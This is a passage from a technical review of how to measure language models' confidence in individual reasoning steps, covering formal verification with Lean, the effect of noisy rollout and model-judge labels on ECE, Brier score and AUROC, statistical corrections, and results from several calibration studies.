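A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language and accepts one only if every inference follows from its rules. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, used a proof assistant called Lean 4 to check ordinary written solutions one step at a time:

1. A language model divides the solution into steps.
2. GPT-4o reads the problem, the earlier steps and the step to be checked. It writes a Lean theorem that would support the step, usually with the earlier results as premises and the new claim as the conclusion. Lean checks that the theorem is properly written, and GPT-4o has up to three attempts.
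3. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model trained to write formal proofs, makes up to 16 attempts to prove the theorem. Lean checks each one.

Each step gets one of four verdicts: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved. Because the premises can come from earlier steps, a proof supports a step's local validity, meaning that the step follows from its premises. In the flawed solution to Ana's problem, 18 + 25 = 43 has a proof even though it uses the result of the previous step, 5 × 4 = 25, which has no proof when translated correctly.

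Lean verifies that the proof is correct, but not that the theorem means the same thing as the step. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount. The theorem's premises are that the sale price is 14.40 and that it equals 0.4 times the original price, and its conclusion is that the original price is 36. This is all correct, but the translator had to derive the 0.4 from the discount. Suppose a solution misread "60% off" as "60% of the original price" and gave $24. If the translator made the same mistake and wrote 0.6, Lean would accept a proof of the wrong price.

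Such mismatches were common. GPT-4o produced properly written theorems for 30,809 of 43,652 steps (about 70%). Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini compare these theorems with the original steps, and it rated 18.6% of them a poor match. These ratings are also labels from a model judge, and the same developer made both the judge and the translator.

The prover succeeded on 81.2% of the theorems, but a missing proof is also hard to interpret. It could mean that the step is wrong, the translation is wrong, or the prover needed more attempts. None of the four verdicts means that a step has been shown to be false, which would require proving its negation. The final answer was correct for 56.7% of the proved steps and 40.4% of the unproved ones. This difference is fairly small, but the final answer is a poor test of local validity.

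Liu and colleagues consider the verdicts too noisy to score each step precisely, so they train a small neural network to turn the sequence of verdicts into one score for the whole solution. They used this score to choose one of five Llama 3.1 solutions to each problem in a 500-problem subset of MATH, and 55.1% of the chosen answers were correct. The best PRM they tested reached 58.1%, and combining the formal score with a PRM gave 60.0%. The gain from combining them fits the view that validity and the chance of success are different information.

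These results come from models released in 2024, and newer ones would probably translate and prove more of the steps. A proof is strong evidence that a step is valid once somebody has confirmed that the theorem matches the step. But a calibration test also needs reliable labels for invalid steps. A test limited to proved steps would contain no known errors, so a model that wrote 100% after every step would get a perfect score. The test also needs to cover all kinds of reasoning. Lean proved about 57% of the steps in the study, and only 873 of the 30,809 theorems were about geometry, which Liu and colleagues say can be difficult to express in Lean.

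## How the label changes a calibration score

Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of ten steps, each from a different solution to the same problem. Each step follows a correct prefix, so local validity and prefix correctness give the same labels. Human readers judge eight of the steps valid. A strong completer repairs one of the two mistakes, so nine steps get positive hard rollout labels. A weak completer runs eight rollouts from each step. Five succeed from each of six valid steps, six from each of the other two valid steps, and one from each invalid step, so its soft labels average 0.55.

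| Label | Average label | Apparent fault | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.80 | Overconfident by 10 points | 0.10 | 0.170 |
| Hard, strong completer | 0.90 | None | 0 | 0.090 |
| Soft, weak completer | 0.55 | Overconfident by 35 points | 0.35 | 0.170 |

If the ratings refer to validity, the first row is the right test and the model is overconfident by ten points. The hard labels don't show this overconfidence because they mark a mistaken step as correct if the mistake is later repaired. The soft labels measure the weak completer's chance of success, not validity.

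The Brier score is the same in the first and last rows, although one gap is three and a half times the other, so the Brier scores alone don't show that the labels disagree. When all the ratings are equal, the Brier score is the squared gap plus the variance of the labels. The human labels are all 0 or 1, and their variance of 0.16 plus a squared gap of 0.01 gives 0.17. The soft labels are closer together, and their variance of 0.0475 plus a squared gap of 0.1225 also gives 0.17.

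### How label errors shift the share of correct steps

Suppose a share $a$ of the steps at some confidence level is truly correct. The automatic labels accept wrong steps at rate $\alpha$ and reject correct ones at rate $\beta$. The share they accept is then

$$q = a(1-\beta) + (1-a)\alpha.$$

Two invented pairs of error rates illustrate this effect when 80% of steps are correct. *Lenient* labels, which a strong completer might produce, have $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.02$. They mark 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 88.4% of the steps as correct. *Strict* labels, which a weak completer might produce, have $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and mark 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 62% as correct. A model that assigns 90% confidence to these steps is overconfident by 10 points, but appears overconfident by 1.6 points on the lenient labels and by 28 points on the strict ones.

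*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to model judges of whole answers and shows that the labels overstate accuracy when the true share of correct answers is below $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and understate it above that point. That point is 96% for the lenient labels and 29% for the strict ones. Most steps in a typical solution are correct, so a given rate of false rejections produces more wrong labels than the same rate of false acceptances. With 80% of steps correct, rejecting 5% of the correct steps cancels out accepting 20% of the wrong ones.

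Labeling errors in opposite directions can cancel out and make poor labels look good. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a model judge made eight errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which moved the measured rate by only four percentage points. But in a calibration test, errors that cancel at one confidence level will not cancel at another. The table shows a model that is perfectly calibrated at four levels of confidence.

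| Confidence and true accuracy | Accuracy on lenient labels | Accuracy on strict labels |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 64.4% | 29.5% |
| 50% | 74.0% | 42.5% |
| 70% | 83.6% | 55.5% |
| 90% | 93.2% | 68.5% |

With equal numbers of steps at each level, this model has an ECE of 0.19 on the lenient labels and 0.11 on the strict ones, although its true ECE is zero. The lenient labels make it look very underconfident on its weakest steps, and the strict labels make it look overconfident on its best ones.

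Adjusting a model's confidence scores to fit unreliable labels can worsen its calibration. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, tried this with an image classifier that separates animals from vehicles, using three people's labels for each image. Fitting the scores to the average of those labels cut the expected calibration error (ECE) measured on them from 0.028 to 0.005, but raised the ECE measured on the dataset's original labels. On census income data with simulated label errors, the same kind of adjustment raised the true ECE from 0.066 to 0.092, while a version that corrected for the errors lowered it to 0.008.

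### Recovering the true share

If the error rates are known, solving the formula for $a$ removes the bias:

$$a = \frac{q - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}.$$

The lenient labels give (0.884 − 0.5)/0.48 = 0.8, and the strict ones give (0.62 − 0.1)/0.65 = 0.8. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on correcting disease rates for imperfect screening tests.

Hanada and Futami apply the correction within each confidence bin, as ECE requires, by replacing each label $y$ with $(y-\alpha)/(1-\alpha-\beta)$ and averaging the results. With the lenient labels, an accepted step counts as 1.04 and a rejected one as −1.04. Neither value is a valid probability, but the corrected labels average 0.8 when 88.4% of steps are accepted.

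The price is precision. Dividing by 0.48 roughly doubles any sampling error in $q$, and the estimate breaks down completely as $\alpha + \beta$ approaches 1, where the labels carry no information. The error rates also have to come from somewhere, usually a sample of steps that people have checked. Suppose they check 100 steps and find 80 correct and 20 wrong, while the set of automatic labels is large enough to contribute almost no sampling error. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues give leads to these margins:

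| How the true share is estimated | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Lenient labels, corrected | ±10.5 points |
| Strict labels, corrected | ±12.4 points |
| Judge with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.03$, corrected | ±4.6 points |
| The 100 human labels alone | ±7.8 points |

Using either set of rollout labels does worse than using the 100 human labels alone. Only the accurate judge does better. Lee and colleagues found a similar limit with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested would have given a more precise estimate than the human votes alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough.

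Most samples contain few wrong steps, and $\alpha$ depends entirely on them. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the two error rates for a set of film recommendations was based on three human labels. Three of the four corrected rates were negative, and the uncorrected rates remained the study's main result.

### When error rates depend on difficulty

The correction within bins assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same at every level of confidence. Rollout labels probably violate this assumption. Valid steps are labeled incorrect mainly on problems that the completer rarely solves, and a model may well be less confident on those problems.

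Suppose a perfectly calibrated model writes 1,000 steps on easy problems, rating each 95% likely to be valid, and 1,000 steps on hard problems, rating each 60% likely to be valid. On the easy problems, the completer repairs half the mistakes and always reaches the correct answer from a valid step. On the hard problems, it repairs a tenth of the mistakes and fails to reach the correct answer from 40% of the valid steps.

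| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 95% | 60% |
| Truly correct steps | 950 | 600 |
| Steps the labels accept | 975 | 400 |
| Corrected with average error rates | 119% | 36% |
| Corrected with each group's own rates | 95% | 60% |

Over all 2,000 steps, the labels mark 65 of the 450 wrong steps as correct and 240 of the 1,550 correct steps as wrong, so the average error rates are $\alpha = 0.144$ and $\beta = 0.155$. Correcting the whole set with these rates recovers the true share of correct steps, 77.5%, but correcting each group separately with the same rates gives an impossible 119% for one and a far too low 36% for the other. The ECE should be zero, but it is 0.11 with the raw labels and rises to 0.24 after the group corrections.

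Varying difficulty causes a problem when a model is, reasonably, less confident on harder steps, because the label's average error rates then don't hold in every confidence bin. They would hold if confidence were unrelated to difficulty both among correct steps and among wrong ones.

Using each group's own error rates solves the problem. In work on classifiers with randomly corrupted labels, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that calibration needs only the average error rate in each bin, so we don't need to know which labels are wrong. Estimating these rates for reasoning steps is still demanding, because people must check enough correct and wrong steps at every confidence level. A single constant rate is more convenient. Li and colleagues use one in their mathematical model of rollout noise, but acknowledge that the real noise depends on the step.

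Hanada and Futami can also estimate the error rates without any true labels, using the pattern of agreement among three or more labellers. This method requires the labellers' errors to be independent given each step's true label. Model judges that tend to make the same mistakes would break this condition, and the method would underestimate their error rates because it would count their agreement on wrong labels as accuracy.

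### What happens to AUROC

Mislabelling affects AUROC differently, because AUROC compares steps with each other. Let $A$ be the true AUROC, $\pi_1$ the share of steps labelled "correct" that are truly correct, and $\pi_0$ the share of steps labelled "wrong" that are truly correct. Suppose we draw one step labelled "correct" and one labelled "wrong".

- With probability $\pi_1(1-\pi_0)$, the labels have the pair the right way round, and the step labelled "correct" has the higher confidence with probability $A$.
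- With probability $(1-\pi_1)\pi_0$, the labels have the pair backwards, and that probability is $1-A$.
- Otherwise both steps are truly correct or both are truly wrong. If label errors are independent of confidence within each of those classes, the probability is one half.

These probabilities count a tie as half. Adding the three cases gives

$$A_{\text{observed}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (\pi_1 - \pi_0)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

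The factor $\pi_1 - \pi_0$ is below 1 unless the labels are perfect, so the observed AUROC is closer to 0.5 than the true AUROC. When 80% of steps are correct, the factor is 0.75 for the lenient labels and 0.44 for the strict ones. A true AUROC of 0.80 then becomes 0.72 with the lenient labels and 0.63 with the strict ones.

Strict labels do more damage here because they count a quarter of the correct steps as wrong. Correct steps outnumber wrong ones four to one, so 53% of the steps labelled "wrong" are in fact correct.

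If a researcher compares several sources of confidence on the same steps, such as stated percentages and a probe, the same factor applies to all of them. The gaps between their scores shrink, but their order stays the same, apart from sampling error. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues with the corresponding result for training, that optimizing AUROC on corrupted labels leads to the same best classifier as optimizing it on clean ones.

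The order may change when each model rates its own steps, because the factor also depends on accuracy. If two models both have a true AUROC of 0.80 and their steps are labelled with the strict error rates, the model that gets 80% of its steps right scores 0.63 and the one that gets 50% right scores 0.70, so the less accurate model appears to judge its own steps better.

AUROC can rise when label errors depend on confidence. In the example with easy and hard problems, the model's true AUROC is 0.75, but its AUROC against the rollout labels is 0.83. The completer rejects many valid steps on hard problems, where the model also gives lower ratings, so those low ratings count as detecting errors when they actually reflect difficulty.

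Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that any bias shared by the confidence scores and the correctness labels systematically distorts AUROC rankings. Their experiments examined the length of whole answers, using seven automatic ways of judging correctness and eight confidence methods. Some confidence methods scored better or worse because both their scores and the correctness labels depended on length. Model judges were the least affected by length. For rollout labels on reasoning steps, difficulty is the more obvious shared factor, and the experiments did not test it.

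### Noise in the Brier score

With binary labels, the Brier score changes with the share of steps labeled correct. For steps rated 90%, of which 80% are actually correct, the score should be 0.170. The lenient labels give 0.103 and the strict ones 0.314. Labeling more steps would not bring either score closer to 0.170.

Soft labels add random error as well, because they rest on a limited number of rollouts. Let $p$ be the completer's true chance of success from a prefix, $c$ the model's rating, and $\hat{y}$ the share of $k$ independent rollouts that succeed. Write $\hat{y} = p + \varepsilon$, where the sampling error $\varepsilon$ averages zero and has variance $p(1-p)/k$. Then

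$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c-\hat{y})^2\right] = (c-p)^2 - 2(c-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] = (c-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{k}.$$

The first term measures the model's error. The second would be there even if the model's forecast were perfect.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of calibration in process reward models, notes that the Brier score does not usually reach zero even with perfect calibration. But with soft labels, the score of a forecaster that knew every $p$ would approach zero as the number of rollouts increased.

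*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) compares reward-model scores with rollout success rates in this way. It also reports a version of the Brier score that penalizes only overestimates, but sampling noise affects that version too. If a step's true chance of success is 50% and the reward model predicts 50%, eight rollouts will often produce fewer than four successes, and the correct prediction will count as an overestimate. Averaged over many such steps, the penalty would be about 0.016.

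A researcher who knows the number of rollouts $k$ can subtract the label noise from the Brier score. For each step, $\hat{y}(1-\hat{y})/(k-1)$ is an unbiased estimate of the noise, $p(1-p)/k$. In the ten-step example, this estimate averages 0.029, so the Brier score on the weak completer's labels falls from 0.170 to 0.141. The correction matters when studies use different numbers of rollouts, or when each model writes its own solutions and the prefixes differ. It isn't needed to compare two sets of ratings on the same labels, because the noise adds the same amount to both scores on average. It requires at least two rollouts, so it can't be used when the final answer is the only label.

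### Dividing by the completer's solve rate

Removing the noise barely changes the 35-point gap between the weak completer's soft labels and the model's ratings, because most of that gap comes from the completer's limited ability. Ding and colleagues try to correct for completer ability by dividing each soft label by the completer's solve rate and capping the result at 1. They reason that a strong completer will succeed more often than a weak one from the same step, but the corrected score should be the same for both.

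Suppose the weak completer solved the problem in 10 of 16 attempts from scratch, a solve rate of 0.625. Dividing the soft labels by this rate raises the valid steps with 5/8 to 1 and those with 6/8 to 1.2, which the cap reduces to 1. The invalid steps rise from 0.125 to 0.2. The average label rises from 0.55 to 0.84, so the model now looks overconfident by six points, compared with ten on the human labels. The two results still differ because each invalid step counts as one-fifth correct.

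The adjustment assumes that a valid step leaves the chance of success at or above its starting level, and that an invalid step brings it below that level. The second assumption can fail when an earlier step has raised the chance. Suppose a completer solves a problem 25% of the time from the start, and a valid step gets past the main difficulty and raises its chance to 80%. If a later mistake cuts the chance back to 25%, the invalid step still gets an adjusted label of 1.

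After the adjustment, the result for a mistake can still differ between completers, because a completer that can often repair the mistake keeps more of its original chance of success.

In the example above, no valid step had a soft label below the solve rate, but in real data some will. If the completer's true chance of success from a valid step is 62.5%, eight rollouts will produce fewer than five successes about 35% of the time. The cap removes overestimates but not these underestimates, so the adjusted label averages 0.89 instead of 1. A model that was rightly certain of such steps would look overconfident by 11 points.

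Errors in the solve rate also affect the calibration score. If the completer had happened to solve the problem in 13 of its 16 attempts, the average label in the ten-step example would be 0.68 and the apparent overconfidence would be 22 points. Ding and colleagues found that estimating the solve rate from 128 attempts instead of 64 gave them better reward models. They designed the adjustment for training data, where it helped, and did not test it as a standard for calibration.

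### Correcting automatic labels with a small human sample

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects a large set of automatic labels directly, without a model of how their errors arise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions. To estimate an average, they take the average prediction over the large set and subtract the average error of the predictions in the small one:

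$$\hat{a} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{f}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - y_j).$$

Here $\tilde{f}_i$ are the automatic labels on $N$ steps that nobody has read, and $f_j$ and $y_j$ are the automatic and human labels on $n$ steps that people have read. The 95% interval is

$$\hat{a} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_{f}}{N}},$$

where $\hat{\sigma}^2_{f-y}$ is the variance of the labelling errors and $\hat{\sigma}^2_{f}$ the variance of the automatic labels.

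Suppose a model rates 10,000 steps at 90%, and hard rollout labels accept 8,840 of them. On these labels, the model is overconfident by only 1.6 points. The researcher then draws another 200 steps at random from those rated 90%, labels them with rollouts, and has people read them:

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts accept | 159 | 19 |
| Rollouts reject | 3 | 19 |

The rollout labels mark 178 of the 200 steps as correct and people mark 162, so the share from rollouts is too high by 16/200, or 0.08. The corrected share is 0.884 − 0.08 = 0.804, with an interval from 0.759 to 0.849. The model is therefore overconfident by about 10 points, with an interval from 5 to 14. The 200 human labels alone would give 0.81, with a wider interval, from 0.756 to 0.864.

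How much the automatic labels help depends on how often they are wrong. If 80% of steps are correct and people read 200, human labels alone have a margin of ±5.5 points. Adding many labels from the accurate judge in the earlier table reduces this to about ±2.9, as if people had read more than 700 steps. Adding the strict rollout labels instead increases it to ±6.0. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) addresses this by giving the automatic labels a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. The best weight for the strict labels is about 0.44, which reduces the margin to ±4.7. Very small samples remain risky because the estimated weight is uncertain. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels for reporting results from a model judge.

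For ECE, the researcher repeats the calculation in each confidence bin, with a separate human sample for each. Separate samples are needed because the labels can err differently from one bin to the next, which average error rates don't capture. With five bins of 200 steps, people would have to read 1,000 steps, which would take about 270 hours at the 16 minutes per step that Pandit and colleagues needed for Olympiad proofs. ECE also adds up the absolute gaps, so sampling errors in different bins accumulate instead of cancelling. In a simulation by Hanada and Futami with 8,000 examples, a perfectly calibrated predictor still had an average corrected ECE of between 0.013 and 0.020. The Brier score is easier to correct because it is a plain average, so the same formula applies with squared errors in place of labels.

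The intervals above treat steps as independent. Steps from the same solution tend to be right or wrong together, so if the sample contains several steps from one solution, the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) drew many comparisons from each scientific paper, so it calculated its intervals by resampling whole papers. A study of step confidence could likewise resample whole solutions.

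The human sample must also come from the same population as the rest of the steps. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased when the share of correct items differs between the two sets, so reusing human labels from an existing benchmark saves work but can bias the result. With the lenient labels, using a benchmark in which half the steps are correct would mean subtracting 0.24 instead of 0.084, giving a corrected share of 64% when the truth is 80%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 80%, provided the labels had the same error rates on both sets. That assumption is doubtful for rollouts if one set contains harder problems, so a fresh random sample is safer.

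Either correction is limited by the accuracy of the human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that when annotators make mistakes, a judge's estimated error rates measure how often it disagrees with them, not how often it is wrong. A researcher who knows the annotators' own error rates can allow for them if, among steps with the same true label, the annotators' mistakes are independent of the judge's. Without those rates, the corrected share estimates the share of steps the annotators would have accepted.

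## Step confidence tested against correctness labels

Researchers who compare a model's confidence with verdicts on its steps mostly take the verdicts from a model judge and don't correct them for labelling errors. Theron's test of stated confidence is the most detailed. In it, four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters wrote 15,200 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. After each step, the models gave a step confidence and an "on-track" rating, the probability that every step so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each solution, so the natural label for the on-track rating is prefix correctness.

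Theron kept only problems that a model had solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts. That left 2,017 solutions with an error and 1,821 without.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with an error | 489 | 701 | 761 | 66 |
| Mean step confidence at the first error | 95.3% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Mean on-track rating at the first error | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
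| Mean on-track rating in error-free solutions | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| On-track rating falls by 10 points or more at the first error | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Same fall at a matched step without an error | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

A model that gives every step the same rating can still be well calibrated, so high confidence at an error does not by itself show poor calibration. Comparing errors with correct steps is more informative, and the ratings are almost the same at both. Llama's ratings contain a little information, since large drops were about twice as common at errors as at matched steps in error-free solutions to the same problem. But more than nine in ten of its errors came without a large drop.

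Theron does not report an ECE or a Brier score, but the counts allow a rough check. At the last step, the on-track rating should match the share of solutions with no errors. For Qwen that share was 58%, so if its rating was still near 95% at the end, it was overconfident by about 37 points. For Mistral the share was 36% and the rating about 99%, a gap of about 63 points. The models often got these problems wrong, so the gaps would probably be smaller on an ordinary set with many easy problems.

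### Step number as an error detector

To calculate AUROC, Theron marked every step from the first error onward as wrong, so wrong steps tend to come late in a solution. Consider two invented five-step solutions, one with an error at step 3 and one with none. Suppose a detector scores steps only by their position, rating later steps as more doubtful whatever the mathematics.

| Rule for the steps after the error | AUROC of step number alone |
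|---|---|
| Mark them all wrong | 0.79 |
| Leave them out | 0.64 |
| Judge each one locally, and both are valid | 0.50 |

On Theron's data, step number alone reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74, well above any of the models' ratings.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step number alone | 0.692 | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.706 |
| On-track rating, all steps together | 0.508 | 0.600 | 0.526 | 0.502 |
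| On-track rating, within position | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| Step confidence, within position | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.522 | 0.500 |

A confidence measure that only fell as a solution went on could therefore score about 0.7 on these labels and look like a useful error detector. The same risk arises wherever researchers label steps this way. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) labels ProcessBench steps by this rule and compares a reward model's scores for correct and incorrect steps. Some of the difference in scores could come from the steps' positions in the solutions.

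Theron corrects for step position by comparing steps only with others at the same position. He calculates an AUROC for each position and averages them, weighting by the number of steps. Step number alone then scores exactly 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. The AUROC of Llama's on-track rating falls from 0.600 to 0.561, so part of its apparent skill came from position. Qwen's rises from 0.508 to 0.537, probably because its ratings tend to drift upwards through a solution, which had lowered its uncorrected score.

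Phi-4's score of 0.500 has a simple cause. It rated almost every step at 100%, so nearly all the comparisons are ties.

The correction doesn't remove differences in difficulty between problems. Third steps on hard problems are more likely to be wrong, so a model that was less confident on hard problems would score above 0.5 even if it never noticed a particular mistake. Theron removed much of this variation in difficulty by dropping the easiest and hardest problems. The scores are therefore a fairly strict test of whether a model notices its errors, and they may understate how well its ratings would separate correct steps from incorrect ones in an ordinary mix of problems.

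Labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain such low scores. The within-position AUROC was still no higher than about 0.56 without the 231 flawed solutions that reached the right answer. An off-by-one label also could not have hidden a fall in confidence, because the average on-track rating hardly changed between the step before the marked error and the step after it.

The formula for label noise in AUROC supports the same conclusion. For a true AUROC of 0.80 to appear as 0.56, the share of truly correct steps would have to differ by only 20 percentage points between steps labelled "correct" and steps labelled "wrong". Claude Opus 5.5's labels separated correct from wrong steps far better than that when Theron checked them against human labels. If the judge tended to accept the mistakes that a model was most sure of, the observed AUROC would be too high, not too low.

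### Whether the two ratings fit together

The two ratings for each step also allow a test that needs no labels. If step confidence is the overall probability that a step is valid, the on-track rating can't exceed the lowest step confidence so far, because the probability that all the steps are valid can't exceed the probability that any one of them is. If step confidence is instead the probability that a step is valid given that the earlier ones are, the on-track rating must equal the product of the step confidences. The step confidences in the solution to Ana's problem were 98%, 97%, 97% and 96%, so the on-track rating at the end should be at most 96% under the first definition and about 89% under the second.

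At the first error, the models' on-track ratings were on average within half a point of their step confidence. The on-track ratings exceeded the product by 9.2 points for Qwen, 1.7 for Llama, 0.6 for Mistral and 0.7 for Phi-4. The models mostly wrote the same number twice, which Theron treats as a failure to accumulate uncertainty. That is right under the second reading, but under the first, the two ratings can be nearly equal if a model's errors tend to occur together. The prompt asked about the step "taken on its own", but that wording doesn't settle which reading applies.

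Consistency is also a weak test of calibration. A model that wrote 100% in both places after every step, as Phi-4 nearly did, would pass on either reading.

### What happens when someone else writes the rating

Theron then cut solutions off after the first error, changed both of the model's ratings to either 95% or 10%, and had the model continue eight times. He did the same with valid prefixes. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

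| | After an error, rated 95% | After an error, rated 10% | After a valid step, rated 95% | After a valid step, rated 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

A low rating led all four models to correct more errors. Phi-4's success rate after an error rose to 38.5% with an added instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever the on-track rating was below 50%. But low ratings also led the models to abandon valid work, so correcting an error after a low rating doesn't show that a model had detected the error. Theron calculates that, without the added instruction, lowering the rating of flagged steps helps overall only if at least 36% of them are wrong for Qwen and 67% for Mistral. The Phi-4 results come from only 25 flawed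 prefixes and 18 valid ones.

The experiment also shows that rollout labels can depend on the rating written after a step. When Phi-4 continued from the same errors, it succeeded 2% or 24.5% of the time, depending on that rating. The rating is part of the text the model continues from, so researchers who run rollouts have to state whether the prefixes include it.

### Reasoning labels and answer labels

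Mavi and colleagues found that stated confidence was similarly poor at separating correct steps from incorrect ones in an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that they fine-tuned for two tasks. On GSM8K, each step is a formula that the model sends to a calculator. On CoQA, each step is a complete answer to one question in a conversation, so step confidence is closer to ordinary answer confidence. Judged against GPT-5's labels, stated step confidence had an AUROC of 0.546 on GSM8K and 0.624 on CoQA.

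It is unclear from the paper whether these AUROCs compare individual steps or whole responses. Its method for flagging a response uses the lowest step score, which suggests that they compare responses. If so, the GSM8K result measures whether a model's least confident step can indicate that a solution contains an error, but not whether it can locate the error.

On GSM8K, no threshold caught more than 10% of the errors unless it flagged everything. At least 90% of the errors must therefore have had the highest rating the model used, much as with Phi-4.

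The researchers scored GSM8K twice, once against labels for the reasoning and once against the final answer. The table shows the results of scoring each step separately.

| Source of confidence | AUROC, reasoning labels | AUROC, answer labels | ECE, answer labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.546 | 0.559 | 0.313 |
| Another copy of Llama as evaluator | 0.676 | 0.669 | 0.159 |
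| GPT-4.1-mini as evaluator | 0.670 | 0.662 | 0.280 |
| Classifier trained on labelled responses | 0.907 | 0.872 | 0.144 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.750 | 0.738 | 0.279 |
| Self-certainty, from token probabilities | 0.395 | 0.342 | 0.320 |

Five of the six sources did slightly worse against the answer labels, as one would expect if the scores were sensitive to flaws that did not make the answer wrong. The sixth, stated confidence, did slightly better, but the difference is too small to mean much. The choice of label matters little in most of these comparisons because the two labels usually agree. The model reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, as with the invented ages, in only 60 of 879 test cases.

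The label matters most in those 60 cases. The trained classifier, scoring step by step, detected 60% of them, while the model's stated step confidence detected none.

The paper's accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with that count of 60 cases in 879. The model got 65.6% of answers right but had a step-level accuracy of 47.6% on GSM8K. If step-level accuracy is the share of solutions with no flawed step, the 60 cases account for less than 7 points of the 18-point gap. The figures may come from different samples.

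The ECE values measure calibration only on the final answer, so an ECE of 0.313 does not mean that the model's confidence in its steps was off by 31 points. The values do show that combining step scores can worsen calibration. When the classifier scored whole responses instead of separate steps, its AUROC against the answer labels was almost the same, at 0.869, but its ECE was 0.075 instead of 0.144. If the researchers used the lowest step score as the score for the response, the higher ECE is likely because that score doesn't estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The answer may be correct despite one doubtful step, and the risk of error may add up over several steps that each seem fairly safe.

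### Agreement with correct solutions

*Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* reports AUROC and ECE against labels for individual steps. GPT-4o labeled the steps after seeing the problem, the correct answer and the steps. It was instructed to check that each result was right for the operation described and that each step followed from the problem or earlier steps. The instructions did not specify how to label a step that follows validly from an earlier mistake.

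The study's own method, Stepwise Confidence Attribution, samples 20 solutions to a problem, picks out those with the right final answer, and gives a step a high score if similar steps appear in them. One version compares the wording of steps, and another trains a small network on graphs of how the steps depend on each other. Neither measures how sure the model is. The researchers also tested measures taken from the model itself, such as P(true), for which they asked the model whether a step is correct and used the probability of the reply "true".

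The table gives AUROCs for MoreHopQA, a set of questions that each require several facts. The first number in each cell covers every wrong step, and the second covers only the first wrong step of each solution.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(true) | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.52, 0.52 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Token probability | 0.40, 0.49 | 0.25, 0.30 | 0.32, 0.47 |
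| Token entropy | 0.55, 0.56 | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.68 |
| Agreement with correct solutions (graph version) | 0.65, 0.62 | 0.81, 0.79 | 0.66, 0.68 |

P(true) was close to chance throughout. Token probability was worse than chance, meaning that wrong steps tended to have higher probabilities than correct ones. Position may partly explain this, because text often becomes more predictable towards the end of a solution, where steps that inherit an error are also more common. When the researchers left out the later wrong steps, the AUROC moved close to 0.5 for two of the three models, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

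The ECE values for P(true) are high, ranging from 0.46 to 0.74 across the three models and three datasets, but they don't show overconfidence. On MATH problems, the ECE for Phi-4-reasoning was 0.74. Of the 80% of steps with the highest scores, 75.5% were correct, and because the ranking was almost random, the share among all steps must have been similar. An ECE of 0.74 is then possible only if nearly all the scores were close to zero. These low scores reflect how the researchers calculated P(true) more than the model's doubts. The model may have spread its probability over other replies, such as "correct" or "yes". Dividing the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false" would reduce this problem.

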